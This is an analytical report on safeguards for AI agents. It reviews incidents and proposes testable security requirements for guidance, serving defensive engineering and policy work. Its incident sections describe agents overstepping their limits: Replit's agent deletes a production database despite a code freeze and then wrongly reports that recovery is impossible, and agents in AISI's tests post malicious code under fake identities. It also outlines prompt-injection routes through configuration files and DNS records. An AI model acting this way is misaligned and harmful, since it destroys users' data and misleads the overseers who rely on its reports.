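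A team can measure how well approval works by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, but the result applies only to the kinds of errors planted and the workload tested. A catch rate measured at 20 requests a day may not hold at 120. The team needs to repeat the test when the volume changes, and to report wrongly refused requests and review time alongside the catch rate. In Anthropic's study, the approval step worked every time, but 86.4% of testers approved the dangerous command.

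## Incidents checked against the four safeguards

Experiments like Anthropic's test one safeguard at a time, under conditions the researchers choose. Incidents show how several safeguards performed together in working systems, although the evidence about them is much poorer. The most useful question about each incident is whether anything outside the model could have blocked the harmful action.

### Replit and the shared database

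In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, an online platform for building software. He was "vibe coding" an app for his company, SaaStr, which runs a community for software entrepreneurs. Vibe coding means describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

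Fortune (2025) reports that a "code and action freeze" was already in force, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. That is a human approval rule, but it existed only as text in the model's input, like the prohibitions in a CLAUDE.md file. SaaStr writes that enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture".

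The agent also had far more access than it needed. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production at the time, so an agent working on a draft of the app could change live customer data. SaaStr, which had assumed that the databases were separate, says the agent ran the destructive commands after some queries came back empty. Developers routinely wipe and rebuild test databases, and the same commands might have done little harm if they had reached only test data. Wang and colleagues likewise trace the deletion to an overly broad sandbox configuration.

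Afterwards, the agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint, which also reversed database changes. SaaStr got its data back. It accuses the agent of lying, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which could explain the wrong answer. The recovery limited the harm more than any of the four safeguards did, although heise online reports that Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

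Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post reproduced by NDTV and said his team had begun separating development databases from production ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the first version of this separation, which let developers preview changes to a database's structure without touching live data. SaaStr reports that the agent now works only in the development environment by default. In August, Replit (2025) gave the agent access to its documentation and redesigned the database screen to make the two databases easier to tell apart. Replit now keeps a history of both databases.

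Separate databases would almost certainly have prevented this loss, because the agent's commands could not have reached the live data. But they don't enforce a freeze, and SaaStr doubts that Replit's new planning-only mode does either. To enforce one, the harness would need a switch that blocks every change until a person turns the switch off. A judge of actions might also have stopped the deletion, since Lemkin had stated the rule plainly and repeatedly, which users seldom do.

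A similar loss followed nine months later at another company. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said in April 2026 that an agent had erased three months of customer data in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Crane blamed the code editor Cursor and the model Claude Opus, while people online blamed Crane. A person watching the agent could not be expected to step in within nine seconds, so a control had to be in place before the command ran.

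### Amazon's coding agent and a misconfigured role

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused a 13-hour outage at AWS the previous December. The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

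Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. In its statement, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment.

Amazon and its employees both describe an agent with broad access. Employees said Amazon treats its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gives them the same permissions, according to Techzine. Amazon said the engineer in this case had "broader permissions than expected". The access-control software presumably enforced the role it had been given, but the role was too broad. Limiting an agent to its user's permissions doesn't help when the user has too much access.

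Amazon says that Kiro by default asks for human authorization before acting. Employees said that a second person normally has to approve changes like these, but that the engineers didn't require this second approval here. A senior AWS employee, quoted by The Decoder, said that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that such outages were "entirely foreseeable". It is unclear whether Kiro asked the engineer for authorization and received it, or never asked.

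Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access, so a colleague now has to agree before someone can work on a live system. This makes a second opinion more likely, but the colleague who approves access doesn't necessarily review each action. They might approve access for a small repair and never see the proposal to delete the environment.

Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. That is true, and Techzine notes that there is no evidence that errors are more frequent with AI tools. Amazon also sells these tools, so it has an interest in whether people call this a user error or an AI error. Either way, an engineer would conclude that the role should be narrower and that deletions should require a second approval.

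It is harder to tell whether an intent check would have helped. Rebuilding an environment can be a legitimate way to fix it, so a judge that checked only whether the action served the task could have allowed it. As with the subscription renewal, someone would have had to write down the missing rule, here that the service had to stay available.

### Open internet access at the AI Security Institute

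The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what new models can do, including how well they can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

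The agents had more access than AISI meant them to use. AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools, but this also let them create accounts, post on public websites and message strangers. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. No agent broke out of the sandbox, which kept the agents away from AISI's other systems. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes the problem as available capability that was "broader than its intended authority".

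AISI had never stated the limits of that authority, such as that agents should not contact people or should use the connection only for downloads, because earlier models had not clearly needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the intended scope. This explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also exceeded the scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

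A narrower network limit would probably have prevented most of the 19 actions. AISI already used fine-grained limits in its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind. But a list of permitted sites that included GitHub as a source of tools could also have let the agent propose code there, so the limit would have to distinguish downloading from posting.

No component compared the agents' actions with the task while the agents worked. The out-of-scope actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It is now building monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, which is a form of intent validation. This monitoring will probably work much better if someone writes down the scope first,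 as was the case for the permission judges that Yang and colleagues tested.

Filtering what the agents read would have been difficult. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. A filter trained on hostile instructions might not flag a friendly offer of help.

Human approval stopped the most serious action, but in a system that AISI didn't run. The project's maintainer reviewed the proposed code and refused it. The code came from a stranger, which invites more suspicion than a routine request from one's own agent. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. This is the clearest case of the three in which a limit contained an error.

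AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it says several attempts came close to succeeding. AISI had turned off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse, and these configurations aren't available to the public. AISI can't yet estimate how likely such actions are in other settings.

### Hijacked coding assistants

None of these incidents began with an outside attacker. Some of the most recent evidence on prompt injection in workplace products comes from researchers who found and disclosed weaknesses. *AI Agents Are Creating a New Enterprise Security Gap* (Freestone, 2026) summarizes five disclosures from the last week of June 2026, two of which involved coding assistants.

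Wiz Research found that Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding assistant, could automatically run malicious configuration files. The flaw scored 8.5 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. Other researchers hijacked Claude Code through a DNS TXT record, which is free text attached to an internet domain name, and the attack required nothing from the developer beyond normal work. Freestone mentions no victims of either flaw, so these cases show that an attack was possible but not what harm it would have done.

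The two attacks need different defences. If the software runs a configuration file automatically, training the model to ignore hostile text may make no difference, because the model may play no part in running the file. Ordinary code can refuse any file that lacks a valid signature from a trusted source, and Freestone recommends signed inputs. The harness can also hold an unfamiliar file until the developer approves it, although a busy developer may do so without reading it.

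A signature is much less useful against the DNS attack, since attackers can write whatever they like in the records of a domain they control. Format checks don't help with free text. The remaining options are a filter, which will miss some attacks, and limits on what the assistant can do after reading the record. Freestone, an executive at the security company Kiteworks, also recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, and says most companies give them developer-level access without review.

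### Agents in customers' bank accounts

A detailed incident from a bank or hospital would be especially useful, because mistakes there can cause serious harm and regulators can ask for records. The closest recent case has little detail. In October 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* that sources at several banks had seen agents act independently of their users' instructions. Hale (2026) covered the same finding in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*. Because the sources are unnamed and describe several banks at once, we can't tell which safeguard failed.

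Replit and Amazon each controlled both the agent and the system it damaged, but a bank doesn't run its customers' agents, so it can't add an intent check to another company's harness or improve the approval screen. It can limit what a login allows, for example by offering a separate credential that lets an agent read balances but not transfer money. But if a customer gives an agent their password, the bank may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

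### Limits of public incidents

Public incidents are a biased sample because a safeguard that works, for example by blocking a database deletion, usually doesn't make the news. The most dramatic losses also get the most attention, as in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Larger collections can have the same bias. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. It includes only damage, so it can't show how often agents work without causing any. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product for controlling agents.

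AISI's report is unusual because it gives the total number of runs. But 10 out of 122 is not an error rate for agents in ordinary use, because the runs had open internet access and the filters were disabled. The runs also weren't fully independent, since some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

Several reports of one event may also rest on the same few sources. GeekWire, Techzine and The Decoder all draw on the Financial Times for what Kiro did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records the outage but qualifies the main claims with "reportedly" and gives only an approximate date. The entry makes the dispute easier to find but adds no independent account of the event.

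Companies know the most about their own failures but have reasons to be selective in describing them. After reports in March 2026 of outages on Amazon's shopping site, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But Fortune (2026) describes internal documents that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, that reference disappeared before the staff meeting to discuss the outages. An outsider can't tell whether someone was correcting a mistake or softening an embarrassing finding. Customers can be selective too. SaaStr's account comes from an angry user with an obvious interest in blaming the platform.

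Amazon's wiki incident also doesn't fit the four safeguards well. The wiki page was outdated but not hostile, the tool only gave advice, and a person carried out the change. Checking that the source was current would have helped more than any of the four.

Claims about what would have prevented an incident are counterfactual, and some are stronger than others. It is easy to believe that an agent couldn't have deleted a production database it had no access to. The claim that a judge would have blocked the deletion is weaker, because judges miss some harmful actions. The claim that a person would have refused is weaker still, because few testers did in Anthropic's study.

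Replaying an incident with the safeguard in place gives better evidence, provided that the team runs it often enough. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs. If AISI added a network limit and then saw five clean runs in a row, it would have learned little, because with no change at all the chance of that is

(34/43)⁵ ≈ 0.31, or 31%.

Thirteen clean runs would bring the chance below 5% if the runs are independent. Replaying the Replit or Amazon incident would also require a copy of the system as it was beforehand, which outsiders don't have.

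### Four cases compared

In the table, "present but not enforced" means an instruction, default or usual practice called for the safeguard, but nothing enforced it. "Enforced but insufficient" means a control worked as configured, but the unwanted action still happened. "Effective" means the safeguard stopped the action. "Not reported" marks gaps in the published accounts, and "not relevant" marks cases with no sign of hostile text. The bank case has too little detail to include.

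| Incident | Intent validation | Input sanitization | Least privilege | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Absent | Not relevant | Absent | Present but not enforced |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Not reported | Not relevant | Enforced but insufficient | Present but not enforced |
| AISI, July 2026 | Absent | Not reported | Enforced but insufficient | Absent at AISI; effective at the open-source project |
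| Amazon Q Developer flaw, June 2026 | Not reported | Absent | Not reported | Absent |

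## How guidance could state safeguards that can be built and tested

Replit, Amazon and AISI responded to their incidents with specific fixes. Replit separated its development and production databases, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, and AISI is narrowing its agents' network access. An engineer could build any of these from a one-line description, and a tester could check the result. Most guidance on agents is much vaguer, and many of the companies that would have to follow it have asked the US government for something more precise.

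### What implementers asked for

They did so in response to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), issued in January. NIST published an overview of the responses in May as report AI 800-5. In that report, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these concerns are holding back adoption. Commenters also agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

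Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, give more detail. They work at the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, and summarized more than 80 substantive comments. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks to agents instead of writing a new one. The most repeated concrete requests were:

- a profile or overlay for agents, meaning a version of an existing framework adapted to them
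- a deterministic layer that enforces policy
- agent identities with limited credentials
- least privilege for tools and code
- monitoring during a run, with a way to undo actions
- human oversight that increases with risk
- standardized evaluation

The think tank lists requests that came up often but gives no count for each. The list includes least privilege and human oversight but not intent validation or input sanitization. Several commenters argued that a model's own resistance to attack is not enough and that agents need at least one deterministic control outside the model. Docusign, which sells document-signing software, warned of an agent that agrees to a $1 million renewal without a checkpoint, which is almost the same problem as the invoice agent's subscription renewal.

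The commenters chose to respond, and many sell the kind of product they recommended. Okta, an identity company, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, favours virtual machines over lighter forms of isolation. Cybersecurity Dive reports that industry groups also asked NIST for reference implementations (working examples that engineers can copy), a request less tied to any one product.

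Anthropic and Perplexity both sell agents, and they disagree about how specific guidance should be. Anthropic wants the government to prioritize measurement, evaluation and information-sharing over technical mandates, because specific requirements could lock in designs before anyone knows which work best. It says there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving. In Perplexity's response, Li and colleagues ask NIST for a layered reference architecture that practitioners can use as a checklist for designing, deploying and auditing agents. They also want at least one layer whose decisions don't depend on a language model, such as a list of permitted tools or a limit on the number of transactions.

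Each position suits the company that holds it. Guidance that calls for measurement without mandates would leave Anthropic free to change its products. Anthropic also created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, and it prefers standards from industry-led bodies like the one that now looks after MCP. Perplexity writes that deterministic controls are already widely deployed, so a requirement to use one would probably be easy for it to meet. But the companies' views are closer than they appear from their recommendations. Like Perplexity, Anthropic relies on hard limits around the agent to contain whatever gets past other defences, and both companies want tests that resemble real use.

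Anthropic adds that NIST can standardize tests of models and classifiers more easily than tests of approval screens and other product features, which vary from product to product. This variation makes it hard to standardize tests of how well people use a screen, but it matters less for testing the approval step itself, since a script can check in any product whether an action runs before someone has approved it.

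Since then, the government has met one of the requests. Anthropic and Microsoft had pointed out that the standard definition of a security incident doesn't fit an agent that causes harm while using access it was given. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduced the "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence), in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" set by its operator. The ten practices are voluntary and refer to specific controls in NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, as most commenters wanted. But two engineers could still easily disagree about whether the subscription renewal was "significant", or whether the company had an implicit policy against it.

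### Sorting controls by how far a test can prove them

Guidance could be more precise if it stated how much a tester can prove about each control. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) does this for the OWASP MCP Top 10. This list is separate from the agentic Top 10 and covers risks in MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to an agent. For each risk, an analyst answers up to four questions about the main control.

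1. Can a unit test prove that the control works? If not, skip to question 3.
2. Can someone bypass the control without exploiting a software bug? If not, confidence in the control is high.
3. Does the control work predictably for threats that pass through the server, but fail against threats from outside it? If so, confidence is medium.
4. Can someone get around the control with encoding, new wording or the model's unpredictable behaviour? If so, confidence is low.

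Krakauer and Schaad also assign each risk to the server, a gateway that oversees several servers, or the protocol itself, depending on where a control can best address the risk's cause.

| Where a control can best act | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Exposed secrets; excess privileges; weak authentication | Compromised software components; command injection | None |
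| Gateway | None | Missing audit records; unapproved servers | None |
| Protocol | None | None | Poisoned tool descriptions; subverted intent; over-shared context |

For example, a server can check a login token with ordinary code. Engineers can test that the code rejects expired tokens, and an attacker would need a bug to get past it, so confidence in the check is high. A filter for hostile instructions can pass a test on known attacks, but an attacker can still get past it by rewording an instruction, without exploiting a bug. The text passes through the server, so this failure isn't due to a threat outside the server. Confidence in even a well-written filter is therefore low.

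The same risk can have controls at all three confidence levels. Krakauer and Schaad give the example of an attacker who floods the model's context with text. A limit on how often the server accepts requests gets high confidence. A cap on the size of one server's responses gets medium, because other servers can still fill the context. A limit on the server's share of the total context gets low, because the server can't enforce it when the protocol has no way to report how much space is left. Guidance that only said to "prevent context flooding" would hide these differences.

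They tried the mapping on a company's file-transfer server, and one of them took part in the work. The token checks behaved as predicted. The team also tried to wrap outside content in markers showing where it came from, but this failed because MCP has no way to carry or recognize such markers. The team did not mask sensitive fields because that would have made the product less useful, and it left gateway controls to its customers.

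A server developer can use the mapping to decide which problems to solve, which to pass on and which to stop working on. The mapping is limited partly because Krakauer and Schaad took the server developer's viewpoint and did not consider defences in the harness. A design like CaMeL can keep labels on untrusted data there, even though the protocol doesn't carry them. A "low" rating therefore means that the server can't solve the problem, but another component might.

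Krakauer and Schaad also write that the questions give the same result whoever applies them, but they report no test with a second analyst. Some answers clearly require judgement. Command injection gets medium confidence and subverted intent gets low, although in both cases an attacker can use the model to get around the server's controls. The ratings are categories without error rates, and the authors acknowledge that someone would have to attack each control to find out how often it fails.

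### Ranking controls by necessity

A team with limited time also needs to know which controls it can't leave out. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) addresses this with the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university. The framework starts from what an agent can do, such as run code, search the internet or carry out business transactions. For each capability, an organisation records the risks in a register, and each risk comes with recommended technical controls.

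Every entry in the register has to name a part of the system, a way it can fail and the resulting harm. There are three kinds of failure: the agent performs badly, someone manipulates it from outside, or a tool malfunctions. For the invoice agent, one entry might be that a hostile PDF manipulates its business transactions and leads to fraud. The subscription renewal would be a separate entry, because the agent exceeds its authority without outside manipulation. A team that wrote both entries would be less likely to assume that an injection filter covers the renewal.

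The framework sorts controls into three levels by how critical they are. Level 0, or "cardinal", controls are mandatory, which gives the organisation a minimum that individual teams can't skip for speed or convenience. This could help when work on risks competes with other business goals, a problem the IBM developers described.

Khoo and colleagues chose capabilities over tools because tools change quickly and many do the same thing. They argue that separate rules for every tool would soon become obsolete, inconsistent and too restrictive. A rule for "business transactions" still applies if the company changes its payment software. However, a ranking only establishes that a control is mandatory, and the control can still be as vague as an optional one unless someone also writes a test for it.

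### Verification standards and control overlays

A verification standard supplies those tests. OWASP describes its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard* as a catalogue of "testable security requirements" for AI systems, modelled on its standard for web applications. According to the introduction to a Japanese edition, OWASP's *人工知能セキュリティ検証標準*, each requirement has a level from 1 to 3 that indicates the depth of assurance. The same introduction presents OWASP's Top 10 lists as a way to raise awareness and the verification standard as the source of detailed controls. It is therefore a little unfair to criticize the agentic Top 10 for not being a test specification, although companies may still use it as one.

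Beard reports in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, an article from a security consultancy, that version 1.0 of AISVS is now out. In September, OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard specifically for securing agents. Engineers who want requirements beyond the Top 10 can already use these newer OWASP documents.

NIST is taking longer to write its control overlays, which *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as "fully-specified sets" of security controls with supplemental guidance. Each overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular use. An overlay for agents was among the most repeated requests in the comments, but in a January outline, NIST (2026) placed agents in the last of five planned volumes and said it expected to finish the series in 2027. In August, NIST's project page still listed overlays for single agents and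 groups of agents as proposed use cases.

NIST also says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them. This makes the overlays easy to adopt, but two companies could both say they use the agent overlay and have almost no controls in common. A short mandatory list like Singapore's Level 0 would prevent that.

### When two assessors read the same evidence

A requirement is only auditable if different assessors reach the same verdict on the same system. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) tested for this agreement on a small scale in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. Two assessors independently rated 15 security controls in KServe and vLLM, two open-source programs for running AI models. They scored each control from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong), using a written rubric and a list of the files that counted as evidence for that control.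 Both assessed the same saved version of each project.

They gave exactly the same rating in 18 of 30 cases, or 60%, and were within one level of each other in 29, or 96.7%. Because some matches would happen by chance, the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Given how often each assessor used each rating, they would have matched by chance 32% of the time, so

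kappa = (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.41.

When Huang and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, kappa rose to between 0.58 and 0.73, depending on the weighting. They describe this as moderate to substantial agreement.

The "within one level" figure is only partly reassuring, because one level can separate a missing control (0) from a weak one (1). In seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor rated the control as missing and the other found at least some of it. In nine of the 18 exact matches, both assessors found nothing. Excluding those nine cases, they agreed in only nine of 21 (43%).

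The assessors' agreement depended a lot on the kind of evidence. In both projects, they agreed on whether developers had fixed the exact versions of outside software, which they could read from a standard file. They disagreed in both projects about vulnerability scanning, where documentation may describe a scan without showing that anything enforces it. In KServe, one assessor rated scanning 0 and the other rated it 2. Huang and colleagues found that disagreements were concentrated where a document described a control but there was no separate file to inspect. They settled unclear cases by keeping the lower rating.

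Software then converted the ratings into risk levels deterministically, so the same ratings always produce the same result. A solver checked 302 logical conditions, including that a stronger control never raises the assessed risk, and found no counterexample. But two assessors who start with different ratings can still get different results.

The study has only 30 ratings, so the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 77%, and neither project is an agent. But the assessors had better instructions than most guidance for agents provides. Someone auditing whether an agent's input controls are "robust" has no rubric or list of files to work from, so agreement would probably be lower. To make a requirement auditable, its writer should name the record that proves compliance. That record should show the control working, for example a log of blocked test payments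 instead of a written policy of blocking them.

### Four recommendations rewritten

The following requirements apply these ideas to the invoice agent. Each specifies a component, the actions it covers, a test, a threshold, the evidence to keep, an owner and the remaining risk. The numbers are examples, and a company would choose its own based on what it could lose.

For least privilege, the national agencies ask organisations to limit an agent to "the minimum required for its task". A testable version for payments could read:

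> The payment service must accept a payment from the invoice agent only if it names an approved, unpaid invoice, matches that invoice's supplier and amount, and goes to the account in the supplier register. Before each release, a script that takes the model's place must attempt 30 forbidden payments through each of the payment tool, the command line and a second agent. All 90 attempts must fail, and the service must accept correct payments for 200 past invoices in a test copy of the system. The payments team owns this control and keeps the script, its output and the version numbers. The control can't detect an invoice that someone approved by mistake.

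This requirement is enforceable, and it would block the renewal. But it covers much less than the original recommendation, since it doesn't limit which emails or files the agent can read. The company would need a similar requirement for each resource the agent can reach. That is a lot of work, but the original recommendation implicitly requires the same work.

The agencies also ask for "robust input validation and sanitisation for all agent inputs". For supplier documents, that could become:

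> The harness must pass every supplier document through a format check and an injection filter before any model that can propose payments reads it. After each change to the model or filter, testers who know how the filter works must make 100 attempts in each of 40 attack scenarios. With the filter on, the agent may attempt the planted action in at most two of those scenarios. The testers must also report the results with the filter off. The filter may block at most 5 of 1,000 genuine invoices. The harness team owns the filter and keeps the attacks, results and version numbers. A document that passes both checks can still contain a false statement that looks like ordinary business.

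Li and colleagues recommend tests with attackers who adapt to the defence, so the testers know how the filter works. Some current products would fail this test, since a strong automated attacker succeeded in nearly every coding scenario in Anthropic's hardest published test. A company that learned its product had failed would have good reason to rely more on the payment rule.

For intent, OWASP recommends that a system "validate both user intent and agent intent" before high-impact actions. A narrower requirement could be:

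> Before the harness runs a payment, a separate judge must compare it with the user's request and a written scope, and return allow, block or ask. The scope must list the permitted suppliers, amounts and types of commitment, because the judge can't apply unwritten rules. The judge must not see unfiltered supplier text, and the harness must block the payment if it can't read the verdict. In a test with 300 out-of-scope payments, including at least 100 that look routine, the judge may allow no more than eight. It may stop no more than 20 of 2,000 legitimate payments. The accounts manager owns the scope, and the harness team owns the judge and keeps every verdict from the test.

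Eight misses in 300 is a rate of 2.7%, but the test can't establish a rate that precisely. If the judge's true miss rate were 5%, it would have only about a 3% chance of passing, so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is below 5%. Most published miss rates for such judges are above 5%, so the company might have to send more payments to a person or write a more detailed scope.

For human approval, the agencies say that no high-impact action should run "without prior human approval". The invoice agent's version could be:

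> The harness must hold a payment until the person responsible for that budget approves it if the supplier is new, the account has changed or there is no approved invoice. It must build the approval request from the actual tool call and show the payee, the amount, the reason for the hold and the vendor's document. Before each release, a script must confirm that no payment on the hold list goes through if the reviewer refuses it or doesn't answer. Each quarter, reviewers must refuse at least 80 of 100 planted bad requests, with no reviewer handling more than 20 requests a day. The accounts manager is responsible for the list and keeps a record of decisions, including genuine requests that reviewers wrongly refused. Reviewers never see an action that is missing from the list, and they may miss errors unlike the planted ones.

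Ten reviewers who each see one planted request a week would see 100 in ten weeks. If they refuse 80 of them, their true catch rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. That is precise enough to detect a serious decline in attention, but not a small one.

Writing the requirements out in full also exposes a conflict between two of them. The payment service refuses any payment without an approved invoice, but the approval rule lets a manager authorize such a payment. The manager's approval has to create a record that the payment service accepts, or the renewal will fail even after the manager agrees to it. "Least privilege" and "human approval" seem compatible in the original wording, so an engineer might not discover the conflict until a legitimate payment failed.

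### Objections to precise rules

Precise rules can quickly become outdated, as Anthropic warned NIST. Within months of the publication of the inventory of 21 products, some vendors began to offer or expand automated intent checks. A rule from early 2026 that required a person to approve every command would have prohibited the use of an automated judge that caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's own test.

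This argument is stronger against prescribing designs than against prescribing results. The payment requirement would still make sense if the company replaced the model, the harness and the agent's whole way of working. Krakauer and Schaad expect, but haven't tested, that the place where a control can act will stay the same across systems while confidence in the control changes with the software. Some details will go out of date sooner than others, so guidance writers could keep thresholds and attack sets in an annex with an expiry date and revise them more often than the requirement itself.

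Detailed requirements can also encourage box-ticking, in which a team does what the test measures but ignores the requirement's purpose. LatticeFlow's check on the wording of the system prompt might have this effect. A better score can also hide a serious gap. Huang and colleagues recalculated the risk for five projects as if the developers had raised up to eight controls to the highest level. The total risk score fell by between 7% and 18%, but in every project at least one attack technique stayed at the highest feasibility level because a control relevant to that technique was still missing.

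Guidance can reduce box-ticking by requiring tests of outcomes, such as whether a forbidden payment goes through, and by asking companies to report the worst result alongside the total. Testers should also change the attacks and planted requests regularly. A team determined to pass with as little effort as possible will still usually find a way. Vague guidance doesn't prevent this either, since a team can call its controls "robust" without running any test.

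A more serious objection is that testable guidance may favour what is easy to measure. Huang and colleagues' framework has 62 controls, but they could assess only 15 from public files. Evidence for many of the others is in internal reviews, supplier checks or emergency exercises, and these controls may matter just as much. A company could meet every requirement on agents' credentials and sandboxes and still have no good way to handle the subscription renewal, because a test for an expired credential is much easier to write than a test for an unauthorized commitment.

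Testing also costs money. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Princeton researchers argued critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. To show 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, a team would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and to show 99.999%, about 300,000. A small developer probably couldn't afford testing at this scale, though a large vendor might. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones.

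Wallsten and Oh Lam see little risk at present that one company will dominate the rules, because the commenters work on so many different parts of the agent market. They worry more that a standard might adopt one company's design, which every other firm would then have to build around. They also expect a voluntary NIST standard to become a benchmark in negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance. Guidance should therefore specify what a control has to achieve and avoid naming a particular identity system or type of sandbox. It could also include shared tests, so that small developers don't have to write their own.

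### Keeping the broad principles

These objections are good reasons to keep broad principles next to the requirements, but not to return to principles alone. Least privilege has been useful since 1975 partly because it doesn't refer to any particular technology. A requirement from that time about file permissions on a shared computer would help little with an agent that can send email and make payments.

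Principles also cover actions nobody foresaw. Someone writing requirements would probably not have anticipated that the Pi agent would use Claude Code to install a malicious server, but anyone who asked whether Pi needed access to other programs would have had a reason to confine it to its project folder.

A principle can also settle disputes about how a rule applies. Suppose a company requires approval for payments above $5,000, and the agent pays a $9,000 bill in two parts. Both payments comply with the rule as written. The principle that a person should approve high-impact actions shows that the agent has evaded the rule, and the company can then change the rule to count related payments together.

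Aims and testable requirements need different labels. The agencies could keep the sentence on minimum privileges as an aim and list below it testable requirements for common cases such as payments, file deletion and outgoing email. Where no agreed test exists, as with attacks that persist in an agent's memory between sessions, the agencies could say so. Engineers would then know that the work is unfinished, and auditors would know not to accept a policy document as proof that the safeguard works.
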